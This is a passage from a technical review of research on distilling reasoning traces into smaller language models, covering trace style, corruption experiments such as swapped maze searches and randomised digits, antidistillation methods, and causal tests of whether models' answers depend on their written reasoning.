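Some of the extra length was useful. The students of R1 averaged 90.0 percent correct on the short problems, compared with 85.7 percent for related models. Most of that difference came from syllogisms (96.4 against 83.9 percent) and relational reasoning (87.2 against 78.7 percent). Both groups scored about 98 percent in arithmetic, so these problems posed little difficulty for trace length to reflect. Human solving time is also an imperfect standard, because a problem that takes people a long time may be easy for a small model.

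Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the poor placement to imitation and R1's better placement to reinforcement learning. They may be right, but R1 is also far larger than any of its students. The related models are instruction-tuned and may not be the ones DeepSeek started from, so the students may not have lost an ability.

It is also hard to tell how much of a long trace is padding. *Muted Distillation* (2026) found that in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote, almost all of the added length consisted of tokens on which the teacher and student already agreed. The number of these tokens rose from 157 to 271 per turn, while the number of other tokens stayed near 100. But a teacher and student can also agree about the next digit of a sum, so agreement alone doesn't show that a token is padding.

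### Students that keep reconsidering

In the worst cases, the student never answers. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, call this "formalistic long-time thinking", meaning that a small model reproduces the large model's patterns without the logic behind them. In one example, the student model must convey that its major is computer science without using either word. It soon suggests describing software, algorithms and data structures, which would meet the requirement. Then it proposes one alternative after another, each beginning with a phrase such as "Wait, perhaps I could say", and never chooses one.

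They also trained four small models on Sky-T1, a set of traces from the reasoning model QwQ. All four did worse afterwards on nearly every test. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.0 to 44.0 percent on MATH and from 76.2 to 31.6 percent on following instructions in English. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed on MATH but fell from 72.8 to 24.5 percent on English instructions. The large losses are on tasks that seldom need long deliberation, as we would expect if the students had learned to deliberate regardless of the task. Alternatively, the students may have forgotten how to follow instructions while training on other material.

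Yin and colleagues report no-answer rates only for students trained on a different set of traces, which the researchers built themselves. After supervised training on those traces, the 8-billion-parameter student gave no usable answer to 5.4 percent of MATH problems and 1.7 percent of English instructions. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, then raised these figures to 31.8 and 90.9 percent. Most of the endless reasoning they measured therefore appeared after imitation had finished, although imitation may have supplied the phrases that the student then repeated.

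The constructed data also contains marker phrases. A program combined steps written by two ordinary language models and compared the result with the known answer. If the result was wrong, the program could insert "Wait! something is wrong, let's think again" and have a model continue. The phrase then marks a real error, but the student can't see the known answer that revealed it. Students trained on these traces still did at least as well as their starting models on every test, and usually better. Better placement of the marker could explain this, but the two datasets also differ in their authors, their reasoning patterns and how they were put together.

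### Changing the style to harm the student

If style matters to what a student learns, a company could protect a model by changing the style of its traces. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tried this with Gemma-3-12B as the teacher. They collected plain and stylised solutions to the same 200 problems, averaged the model's internal activations over each kind, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes pushes it toward the style. They used four styles:

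- Scratchpad, which is informal and never goes back over a step
- Jargon, which replaces ordinary words with technical ones
- Distractor, which discusses an unrelated subject before solving the problem
- Dead-end, which reaches a wrong answer, retracts it and starts again

An equal mixture of the four made students about 6 to 12 percent less accurate on GSM8K and MATH500 than students trained on plain traces. The teacher's accuracy changed little. The students lost much less accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

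When each style was used alone, digressions did the most damage on GSM8K, cutting the accuracy of the student Qwen2.5-3B by up to 32 percent, even though the teacher was most accurate in this style. The student may have come to rely on the digressions, which had no bearing on the teacher's solution. That would be causal confusion. Alternatively, the student may have lost track of the problem during its own digressions, or learned less because so much of its training text was irrelevant. Removing the digression from a trained student's trace and letting the student continue from there would help separate these explanations.

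These changes affect content as well as style. The digressions add irrelevant material, and the dead ends add mistakes. Steering can also introduce errors. In one trial with a stronger setting, the teacher rounded 50/60 of an hour to 0.83 and gave a babysitter's pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

When Ngo and Chattopadhyay had another language model rewrite the traces plainly, keeping every calculation and removing irrelevant remarks, students could learn from them again. A simpler tool that substituted words and reordered sentences did not help. This suggests that much of the harm came from the traces' organisation and added material, more than from particular words.

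Ngo and Chattopadhyay base their method on Lippmann and Yang's work, which they say showed that students learned more from the uniform imitation traces than from the original ones. In Lippmann and Yang's own results, R1's traces did at least as well as the imitations on every test.

### Signs of a useful habit

Hu, Lu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that students acquire more than a style. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of R1's reasoning traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, and kept the roughly 15 percent that had wrong answers. The student scored 61.2 percent on AIME 2024, up from 16.8 percent before training. Among models trained from the same base only by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, the best scored 50.6 percent.

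The student's vocabulary closely resembled R1's. Both often used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the models trained by reinforcement learning almost never used. To test whether these words affected the student's performance, Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented it from writing them. Its score fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 93.8 to 91.7 percent on the easier MATH500.

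In one response, the student also got around the ban by switching to Chinese mid-solution to write that there might be a better method, and later to write "but wait". Learning only to produce certain words would not explain why the student expressed the same idea in another language. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, still counted an average of 4.39 attempts at a different approach per AIME 2024 response under the ban, down from 7.86 without it.

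In another example, the student has to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. It finds 5,624 and correctly verifies that this number has the property. It then writes "But wait", considers whether a larger number could work, and ends with the correct answer, 5,694. Here "But wait" introduces new work that changes the answer.

That is a single case, and neither the ban nor the judge's counts measure how often it happens. The banned words include ordinary ones such as "but" and "me", so some of the lost accuracy may come from having to avoid them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* found that blocking similar words made reasoning more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the words are essential.

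In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared the internal activations of three students of R1 with those of the Qwen models they came from. They trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features, so that each feature's strength can be compared between the models. Most features were about equally strong in both. Some of those that were much stronger in the students were active where the model questioned its reasoning or verified a calculation.

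When Baek and Tegmark set such features to zero, the student became much less likely to write words such as "Wait", while the original model hardly changed. Strengthening one feature made a student check its answer many times, even for the question "What is 5-1?". Strengthening another made its reasoning short and direct.

This shows that training on traces changes the student internally and that the changes control when it writes these words. But a student that had learned only the style could pass the same test, because it would also need something inside it that produces "Wait". The contrast with the original model also comes partly from how the researchers chose which features to remove, since they selected ones that were stronger in the student. The repeated checking of 5-1 even suggests that whatever makes a student check can operate when no check is needed.

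*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether students learn reasoning or answers. It uses on-policy distillation, in which students write their own solutions and the teacher scores each token. The students were trained on three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: one the teacher had solved in all four attempts, one it had failed in all four, and a random sample. Students trained on the three sets reached almost the same accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the students had absorbed the teacher's reasoning behavior, since the teacher couldn't have given them answers it didn't have.

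The comparison rules out copying of answers but not copying of style, which would also transfer equally well from solved and unsolved problems. The tests on unfamiliar material are better evidence that students learned a habit. After training on English problems, students also improved on Chinese ones and on chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Marker words alone seem unlikely to help a student carry results along such a chain.

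Students can pick up a teacher's weaknesses in the same way. One student was better at science than its teacher, but training it on the teacher's scores for mathematics problems alone lowered its science results below their level before training.

These broad gains appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model. With a teacher of different origin, the gains were smaller, and one student hardly improved on chained problems, even though its teacher was more accurate than the related teacher. R1 has a different origin from the Qwen and Llama models trained on its traces, and the text those students wrote was never scored. Li and colleagues' results are therefore least informative about the students for which the question of style arose.

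## What happens when the training traces are corrupted

A developer can find out what a student needs from its training traces by corrupting one feature of them. For example, the developer could replace the digits in the teacher's calculations with random ones, train a student on the result, and compare it with a student trained on the original traces. De Haan and colleagues made a similar intervention when they replaced the expert's previous action with random noise for their comparison policies in MountainCar.

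If the new student does equally well, it didn't need correct digits in its training traces. But a student trained on the original traces may still use correct digits, because it learned from different data. Testing this requires altering that student's own trace after training.

### Rationales before and after the answer

An early study of this kind, *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024), used three small student models and multiple-choice questions about common sense. The teacher model received each question with its correct answer and wrote a short rationale. Some students learned to write the rationale and then the answer. Others learned to write the answer first, so their developer could stop them before the rationale.

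All three students did better with the rationale after the answer, on all three sets of questions. Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words of each rationale. These are the results for GPT-2 on the CommonsenseQA questions:

| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.20 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.92 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.56 |
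| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 |

A student that answers before writing its rationale can't use that rationale to reach the answer, so learning to predict the rationale's words must have changed its parameters in a way that improved its direct answers. A few words were enough. When the researchers kept only the rationale words with the most influence on the answer and shuffled them, GPT-2 still scored 71.24 percent.

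The fall to 34.56 percent does not prove that a student needs coherent reasoning before its answer, because some of the other scores are too low for that explanation. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent, but Gemma-2B scored 20.52 percent after training on shuffled rationales followed by answers. It probably often gave no usable answer. In a related test, the researchers replaced many of the words with a mask symbol, and students often kept writing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

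The unshuffled rationales didn't always put the reasoning before the answer either. One printed example begins "The answer is B because", so a student that writes such a rationale has chosen its answer before giving any reason.

In mathematics, training a student model on traces that put conclusions before the working harms its learning. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, wanted to publish traces that people could read but competitors couldn't easily train on. They had GPT-4o move intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that led to them. If the teacher worked out 20 × 23 and 3 × 23 and then got 391, the new version would give 391 first and the working afterwards. A student trained on this version has to predict 391 before any of the working appears in its context.

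The average score across four tests in mathematics, coding and science fell from 60.80 to 49.76 percent for the student Qwen2.5-14B, and from 69.76 to 63.65 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o had also removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm from the new order. In a small questionnaire, most readers judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. Unlike a reader, who can go back and connect a result to the working below it, a student has to produce the result before the working.

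The two studies are compatible if commonsense questions need little step-by-step reasoning. A student can then answer them directly and still gain from predicting the rationale afterwards, but it can't do the same with a long calculation.

### Wrong digits, wrong answers and shuffled steps

The best-known corruption experiments on a large pretrained student are by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces in which the reasoning model QwQ had solved a mathematics problem, and then on damaged versions of the same traces. For the version with wrong answers, they instead used 4,618 traces in which QwQ had answered incorrectly. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

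| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All marker words removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. The small differences in the table are too noisy to support strong conclusions, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems and another has 40. For example, removing 20 percent of the marker words lowered the score by 4.0 points, but removing 50 percent lowered it by only 0.4. About three quarters of the drop from training on wrong answers comes from three problems on AIME 2024.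 The large drops from damaged steps are more reliable.

The frequency of the right digit may explain why accuracy barely falls when 70 percent of the digits are randomised but collapses when all of them are. A random digit has a one in ten chance of matching the original. At 70 percent corruption, the right digit therefore still appears in 37 percent of places (the 30 percent left alone plus a tenth of the 70), while each of the nine wrong digits appears in 7 percent. A student model that learned these frequencies exactly would still give the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, the right one appears in only 10 percent of places, as often as any other. The student could also do arithmetic before this training began, so training on random digits had to undo an existing ability.

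The wrong-answer traces are also less corrupt than their name suggests, because QwQ wrote them while trying to solve the problem, and a long attempt can contain many correct steps besides the one that spoils the result. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found the same tolerance for wrong-answer traces on a larger scale. It sorted 48,000 traces by final answer and trained models separately on the 22,222 correct ones and the 25,778 incorrect ones. The incorrect traces produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and the two groups of models had nearly the same average in other reasoning, science and coding. But the final answer is a poor measure of how many steps are wrong. Incorrect traces also tend to come from harder problems, which may make up for some of their faults.

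*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces written by a model, even ones with wrong final answers, can be better training material than correct solutions written by people. It suggests that a student model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. The traces and solutions differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are correct, so the comparison doesn't show that errors are harmless.

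Damaging the steps gives clearer results. After training on fully shuffled steps, the student began more than 92 percent of its responses with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider. It had copied the words without their function. But many of the shuffled traces must have begun the same way, so the student was accurately reproducing a fault in its data.

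When Li and colleagues deleted 67 percent of the steps from the training traces, the student used marker words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote about nine times as much text, but scored 3 points lower. Removing every marker word from otherwise intact traces preserved most of the improvement. Marker words are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to make a student more accurate, so they are unlikely to explain the success of the students trained on GPT-4o's imitation of R1.

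Shuffling destroys the dependencies between steps, so "structure" is a slightly misleading name for what is lost. A step that uses the number 391 makes sense only after the step that computes it. If the order changes, the student has to predict results from a prefix that doesn't contain what they depend on, as it does with the traces that state their conclusions first. Deleting steps has a similar effect. The student seems to tolerate scattered errors in the content of a trace much better than missing connections between its steps.

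### Traces from the wrong maze

The most extreme corruption replaces the whole trace. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, where they trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The original traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm.

A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. It scores each cell by adding the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A cell 5 steps from the start, and 4 columns and 3 rows from the goal, scores 12. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's open neighbors to the list. The trace records each time it adds or explores a cell, and the path comes after the trace.

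Some students learned from the paths alone, and others from correct traces followed by paths. For a third group, the researchers swapped the traces between problems, so each maze came with its own correct path but a record of a search through a different maze.

The table shows how often each student found a path to the goal. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first search are methods for generating mazes without loops. The other two produce more open layouts, one by carving out a random walk and the other by placing walls at random.

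| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Random walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

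The students trained on swapped traces never wrote a legal search of the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as the students trained on correct traces, and much better in the open layouts. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-walls experiment twice, once with a different random starting point for the model and once with a different shuffle of the traces. The students trained on swapped traces did better again both times. Kambhampati and colleagues, several of whom worked on the maze study, suggest that a student needs a consistent pattern to fit, but that the pattern needn't mean anything.

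Part of the advantage may come from the difficulty of writing a correct search. A student that has to search the given maze can make more mistakes than one that only has to write a plausible search of any maze. Among students trained on mazes with random walls, 31 percent of responses contained malformed trace text when the training traces were correct, compared with 4 percent when the traces were swapped. Some students kept writing up to the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a path.

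### Unrelated traces compared with no traces

If unrelated traces are generally useful, they should also help other students and work in other tasks. The table compares the available results. The last row comes from experiments by Li and colleagues, who replaced every step with steps from other problems, which is close to a swap. The word problems come from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the maze study.

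| Student and task | Correct traces | Unrelated traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, Wilson mazes | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Pretrained Qwen3-8B, Wilson mazes | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| Pretrained Qwen3-8B, depth-first mazes | 99.3 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained from scratch, word problems with up to 15 operations | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| Trained from scratch, word problems with exactly 15 operations | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
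| Pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, competition mathematics | 66.3 | 44.5 | 49.5 |

Unrelated traces beat no traces only for the maze students trained from scratch. Everywhere else in the table, they are slightly worse than nothing.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe their results with Qwen3-8B as largely consistent with the main experiment, because the student trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained model. But the student trained on paths alone did better still on four of the five maze types. On depth-first mazes, correct traces added 21 points, while swapped ones added nothing. The meaning of the trace mattered for Qwen3-8B, at least on mazes unlike the ones it had trained on.

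It is unclear why paths alone taught so little to the students trained from scratch. These students had to learn from the training data which cells are next to each other. A trace of a few thousand tokens contains far more examples of neighboring cells than a path does, whichever maze it describes. Qwen3-8B could already work with coordinates, and Valmeekam and colleagues note that its earlier training may have included mazes.

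Extra tokens can also help by giving the model more computation before it answers. When Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer, GPT-2 improved, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens and never matched that of real rationales.

Puduppully and colleagues used computer-generated word problems called iGSM. In one problem, the model is given facts about manatees and their organs and has to work out how many organs a salt marsh contains. Each sentence of the correct trace computes one quantity, using quantities from earlier sentences. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15 percent.

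Students trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations. They solved 57 percent of problems with nine operations, 37 percent with ten and 20 percent with fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, they did little better than always answering 0. Students trained on correct traces still solved 58 percent of problems with 23 operations.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 12 in these students, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute in one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but a swapped trace contains the intermediate results of another problem. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this explains why the word-problem results differed from the maze results. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder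 word problems needed a longer chain of calculations.

The form of the answer may matter too. The answer to a word problem is a single number, but a maze student writes its path one cell at a time and can read each cell before choosing the next, so it does some step-by-step work in the answer itself.

### Why a full swap is a special case

The students trained on swapped traces may have done so well in the mazes because they learned not to rely on what a trace contains. This is an inference from how training works, and the maze experiments didn't test it.

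Call the question x, the trace r and the answer a. When the traces are correct, r is an excellent guide to a, because the search record contains the path. After a full swap, r comes from a randomly chosen problem and carries no information about this one. The best possible prediction then satisfies

$$p(a \mid x, r) = p(a \mid x),$$

so a student that bases its answer on the content of the trace can only increase its loss. Training therefore pushes it to find the path from the maze directly, while the trace's tokens may still provide room for computation.

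Such a student should also be unaffected by mistakes in its own trace. A student trained on correct traces can learn to rely on them, so when its search goes wrong in an unfamiliar maze, it may follow that search to a wrong path. This would help explain the 33-point gap on the random-walk mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, and the results fit the same inference. Accuracy was 64.7 percent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 with half and 60.0 with three quarters, and it was higher when none or all of them were swapped. With a full swap, the student only has to learn to do without a search. With a partial swap, the trace is a good guide in some examples and useless in others, so the student has to learn both to use a search and to do without one, with fewer examples of each.

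This is why success after a full swap doesn't show that ordinary students ignore their traces. Suppose an engineer rewires the brake light to flash at random in every recording, and a policy trained on those recordings drives well. That policy learned to rely on the road because the light was useless. Its success doesn't show that a policy trained on the original recordings also relied on the road.

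The swapped mazes show that a shortcut from question to answer can be good enough for this task. A student trained on uncorrupted traces might therefore have learned the shortcut too, and its accuracy wouldn't reveal whether it had. Tolerance of corruption doesn't show that the teacher's steps are nuisance features, since that depends on whether altering them changes what the teacher does next.

A companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), found similar results in question answering. The researchers trained two small pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. In one example, the passage lists the jobs a person held, and the question asks where else that person worked during a certain job. The correct trace first names the time relation ("during"), then quotes the relevant fact. The researchers trained other student models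 on traces with the wrong relation and the wrong fact, paired with the correct answer.

The wrong traces didn't consistently lower accuracy, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that they could even raise it. The explanation for the mazes would also apply here. A trace that always quotes the wrong fact can't lead to the right answer, so the student has to look up the answer in the passage, and a single lookup needs little intermediate work.

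Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of the test problems. This figure seems to count the problems where both the trace and the answer were right. If so, it doesn't measure how often a student wrote a correct trace and then got the answer wrong, which would be better evidence that the answer didn't depend on the trace.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

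A trace is valid if every step is correct under the rules of the procedure it is supposed to follow. For the mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays each operation in the trace. The program rejects the trace if the student explores a cell that isn't on the list, walks into a wall, never reaches the goal, or gives a path that differs from the one the search found.

Even students trained only on correct traces sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid trace. This was rare on Wilson mazes, where 97.7 percent of correct paths followed a valid trace, but much more common on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a student on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on longer ones.

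| Length of the correct search (tokens) | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

One illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid. The longest traces contain about 850 operations, so an error rate below one in a thousand is enough to invalidate nearly half of them. Length explains only part of the decline. If the student's error rate per operation were the same as on searches of the lengths it trained on, about 78 percent of the longest traces would be valid, but only 52 percent are. The student seems to follow the rules less well when searches exceed those lengths.

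Puduppully and colleagues found the same pattern in word problems. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent on problems with 15 operations to 31.6 percent on problems with 23. About half of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations would pass a check of only the layout and arithmetic, because the mistake was usually a step that used the wrong quantity.

In many of these cases, the student could have gotten its answer from the written trace, mistakes included. This is a simpler explanation than the student getting the answer some other way and writing the trace for show. In 377 of the traces, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In most of the rest, the wrong value happened to lead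 to the right answer. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values.

Writing an invalid trace can also help a model solve a problem. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace and left the rest intact. Students learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences, so none of their traces were valid. With the first 10 percent of sentences scrambled, they did as well as students trained on clean traces, even on problems with 23 operations. With 30 percent scrambled, they solved 75 percent of problems with 15 operations, while students that wrote no trace solved 25 percent. The scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the intact sentences could build on them. When the researchers scrambled everything, accuracy on these 15-operation problems fell to 4.8 percent.

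The same researchers also found something close to causal confusion in students trained only on correct traces. In every training problem, the question asks for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. A student that computes whatever the question requires therefore writes the same trace as one that always works toward the end of the chain. Other researchers had earlier taken the absence of unnecessary steps as evidence that such students plan what to compute.

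Held-out problems of the usual kind cannot separate the two rules, so Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. The students mostly followed the new question, but the old end of the chain still had a small influence on them. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, or from 1.3 to 9.6 percent when the problems had more irrelevant facts. Across all the problems, about nine in ten of the unnecessary quantities lay on the way to the old end of the chain, although such quantities made up at most 28 percent of those available.

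### Reinforcement learning after corrupted traces

Reinforcement learning after imitation could repair invalid traces or make them worse. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their maze-solving models with GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The score didn't depend on whether the trace was valid.

For the student trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. As a share of all problems, correct paths with valid traces fell from about 46 to 39 percent, and those with invalid traces rose from about 11 to 50 percent. The net gain therefore came from correct paths with invalid traces. The most common new fault was exploring a cell without first adding it to the list.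 This might be a harmless abbreviation, or the student might have stopped relying on the search.

Validity does not always decline. The student trained on Wilson mazes improved from 79.9 to 89.6 percent accuracy, and its traces stayed almost entirely valid. Its counterpart trained on swapped traces reached 99.5 percent accuracy but never produced a valid trace.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied the same sequence with a pretrained one-billion-parameter model and GSM8K word problems. They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operator or leaving out a step. They then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and carried the wrong numbers through to the end. Across 361 versions of the training data, they varied the type and position of the mistakes and the share of corrupted examples.

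After training by imitation alone, average accuracy fell from 43.61 percent with clean data to 13.80 percent when every example was corrupt. An answer counted as correct if either of two attempts was right. The most harmful combination was a correct trace followed by a wrong answer, and the least harmful was a wrong trace followed by the correct answer.

This seems to conflict with the small drop in performance that Li and colleagues found from training on wrong answers. But QwQ's wrong answers came from its own attempts, so a student could learn to reason and then report the result. In Misra and colleagues' data, the wrong answer contradicted the trace above it, so a student that learned this pattern perfectly would work out the right number and then write a different one.

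Reinforcement learning removed almost all of the damage. Average accuracy returned to about 60 percent at every level of corruption, and the worst single version ended 1.83 points below the one that started from clean data. The researchers then replaced the worked solutions with eight three-line examples containing false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, this model reached 69.30 percent, compared with 60.71 for the model that had imitated thousands of correct solutions and 35.00 for one that had no imitation training.

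Misra and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model the form of a solution and reinforcement learning taught it to reason. Like Yang and colleagues' ten worked solutions, the eight examples must have helped through something like their layout, which the scoring required the model to follow exactly. Even the model with no imitation training solved 80.1 percent of the problems when given 32 attempts at each instead of two, so it already had much of the ability but used it unreliably.

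These results come from one small model on easy problems whose answers a program can check, and they concern only the answers. In the random-wall mazes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made most of the traces accompanying correct answers invalid, so a recovery in accuracy doesn't show that the written reasoning has recovered.

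## Whether the student's answer depends on its own trace

After a student has been trained on intact traces, a researcher can find out what it relies on by changing the text that comes just before its answer.

Suppose the student calculates 17 × 23 = 391 in its trace. Before it answers, a researcher changes 391 to 381. If the student answers 381, its answer came from the trace. If it answers 391, it either redid the calculation or never needed the trace. In a second test, the researcher keeps the original trace but changes the question to 17 × 24. A student that relies on the trace still answers 391, while one that goes straight from question to answer gives 408.

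Three causal graphs could relate the question, the trace and the answer. The question may determine the answer only through the trace. It may determine the trace and the answer separately, without the trace affecting the answer. Or it may influence the answer both directly and through the trace. Whether students take a shortcut from question to answer depends on which graph is right.

### Two interventions and four graphs

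In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this experiment on ordinary chat models. They divided each response into the instruction (Z), the trace (X) and the answer (Y). To alter the trace, they replaced its numbers with random ones or, in logic problems, negated the last third of its statements. In some tasks they also substituted a correct trace.

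The researchers changed the instruction but not the problem inside it. In some cases they reworded the request, for example by telling the model to work like a detective or a chef. In others they added a hint, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. An arrow from instruction to answer therefore means that the wording or the hint influenced the model's answer, not that the model used the problem.

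| Graph | Altering the trace changes accuracy | Altering the instruction changes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

Bao and colleagues consider the chain ideal. A shortcut from question to answer would show up as a common-cause or isolation structure, because the trace doesn't affect the answer in either.

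The same model can have different graphs in different tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Own trace | Correct trace | Corrupted trace | Own trace and a wrong hint | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 78.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 22.8 | Common cause |
| Three-digit multiplication | 45.4 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 41.2 | Full connection |
| GSM8K word problems | 74.2 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 74.6 | Chain |

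On addition problems, it made almost no difference whether the digits in the trace were right, wrong or the model's own. In 64.8 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 wrote a faulty trace and then gave the correct sum. It could add without a trace, and got 96.2 percent right when it had to answer at once. On multiplication problems, accuracy fell slightly after a wrong hint, which could be chance, but the same hint after a correct trace lowered accuracy from 64.2 to 48.8 percent.

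Across four models and six tasks, only 4 of the 24 combinations were chains. Ordinary supervised training on instructions seemed to make answers depend slightly less on the trace and slightly more on the instruction. In Mistral-7B, the average effect of altering the trace fell from 20.4 to 17.9 points, while the effect of altering the instruction rose from 11.1 to 15.6. However, that model got only about 30 percent of the answers right, and its training didn't involve a teacher's reasoning traces.

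A chain is also a weaker result than it seems. When Bao and colleagues negated statements at the beginning or in the middle of a trace, little changed, and when they reordered the steps, the model usually started a new line of reasoning. They kept the alterations that the model followed. A model that only copies the last line of its trace into its answer would therefore count as an ideal chain.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

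Some of the same researchers extended the tests to reasoning models, which write a long stretch of thinking (T) and then a short explanation (X) before the answer. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) split the trace into these two parts and replaced each with random content while holding the rest fixed. They also added wrong hints to the instruction.

To allow comparison between models of different ability, each model's drop in accuracy was divided by the largest drop possible. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 99.0 percent of three-digit multiplications right with its own explanation and 65.2 percent with a random one. The drop of 33.8 points is 34.1 percent of the 99.0 points it could have lost.

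The table gives the number of tasks, out of six, in which each model showed each graph. An effect on either part of the trace counts as an effect of the trace.

| Model | Main training | Chain | Full connection | Common cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instructions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
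| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed, including reinforcement learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, but not distillation, improves the causal structure of reasoning. Their cleanest comparison is between three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned model had an average accuracy of 76 percent and three chains. Distillation raised accuracy to 84 percent but left the number of chains unchanged. QwQ, which was trained mainly with reinforcement learning, had five chains.

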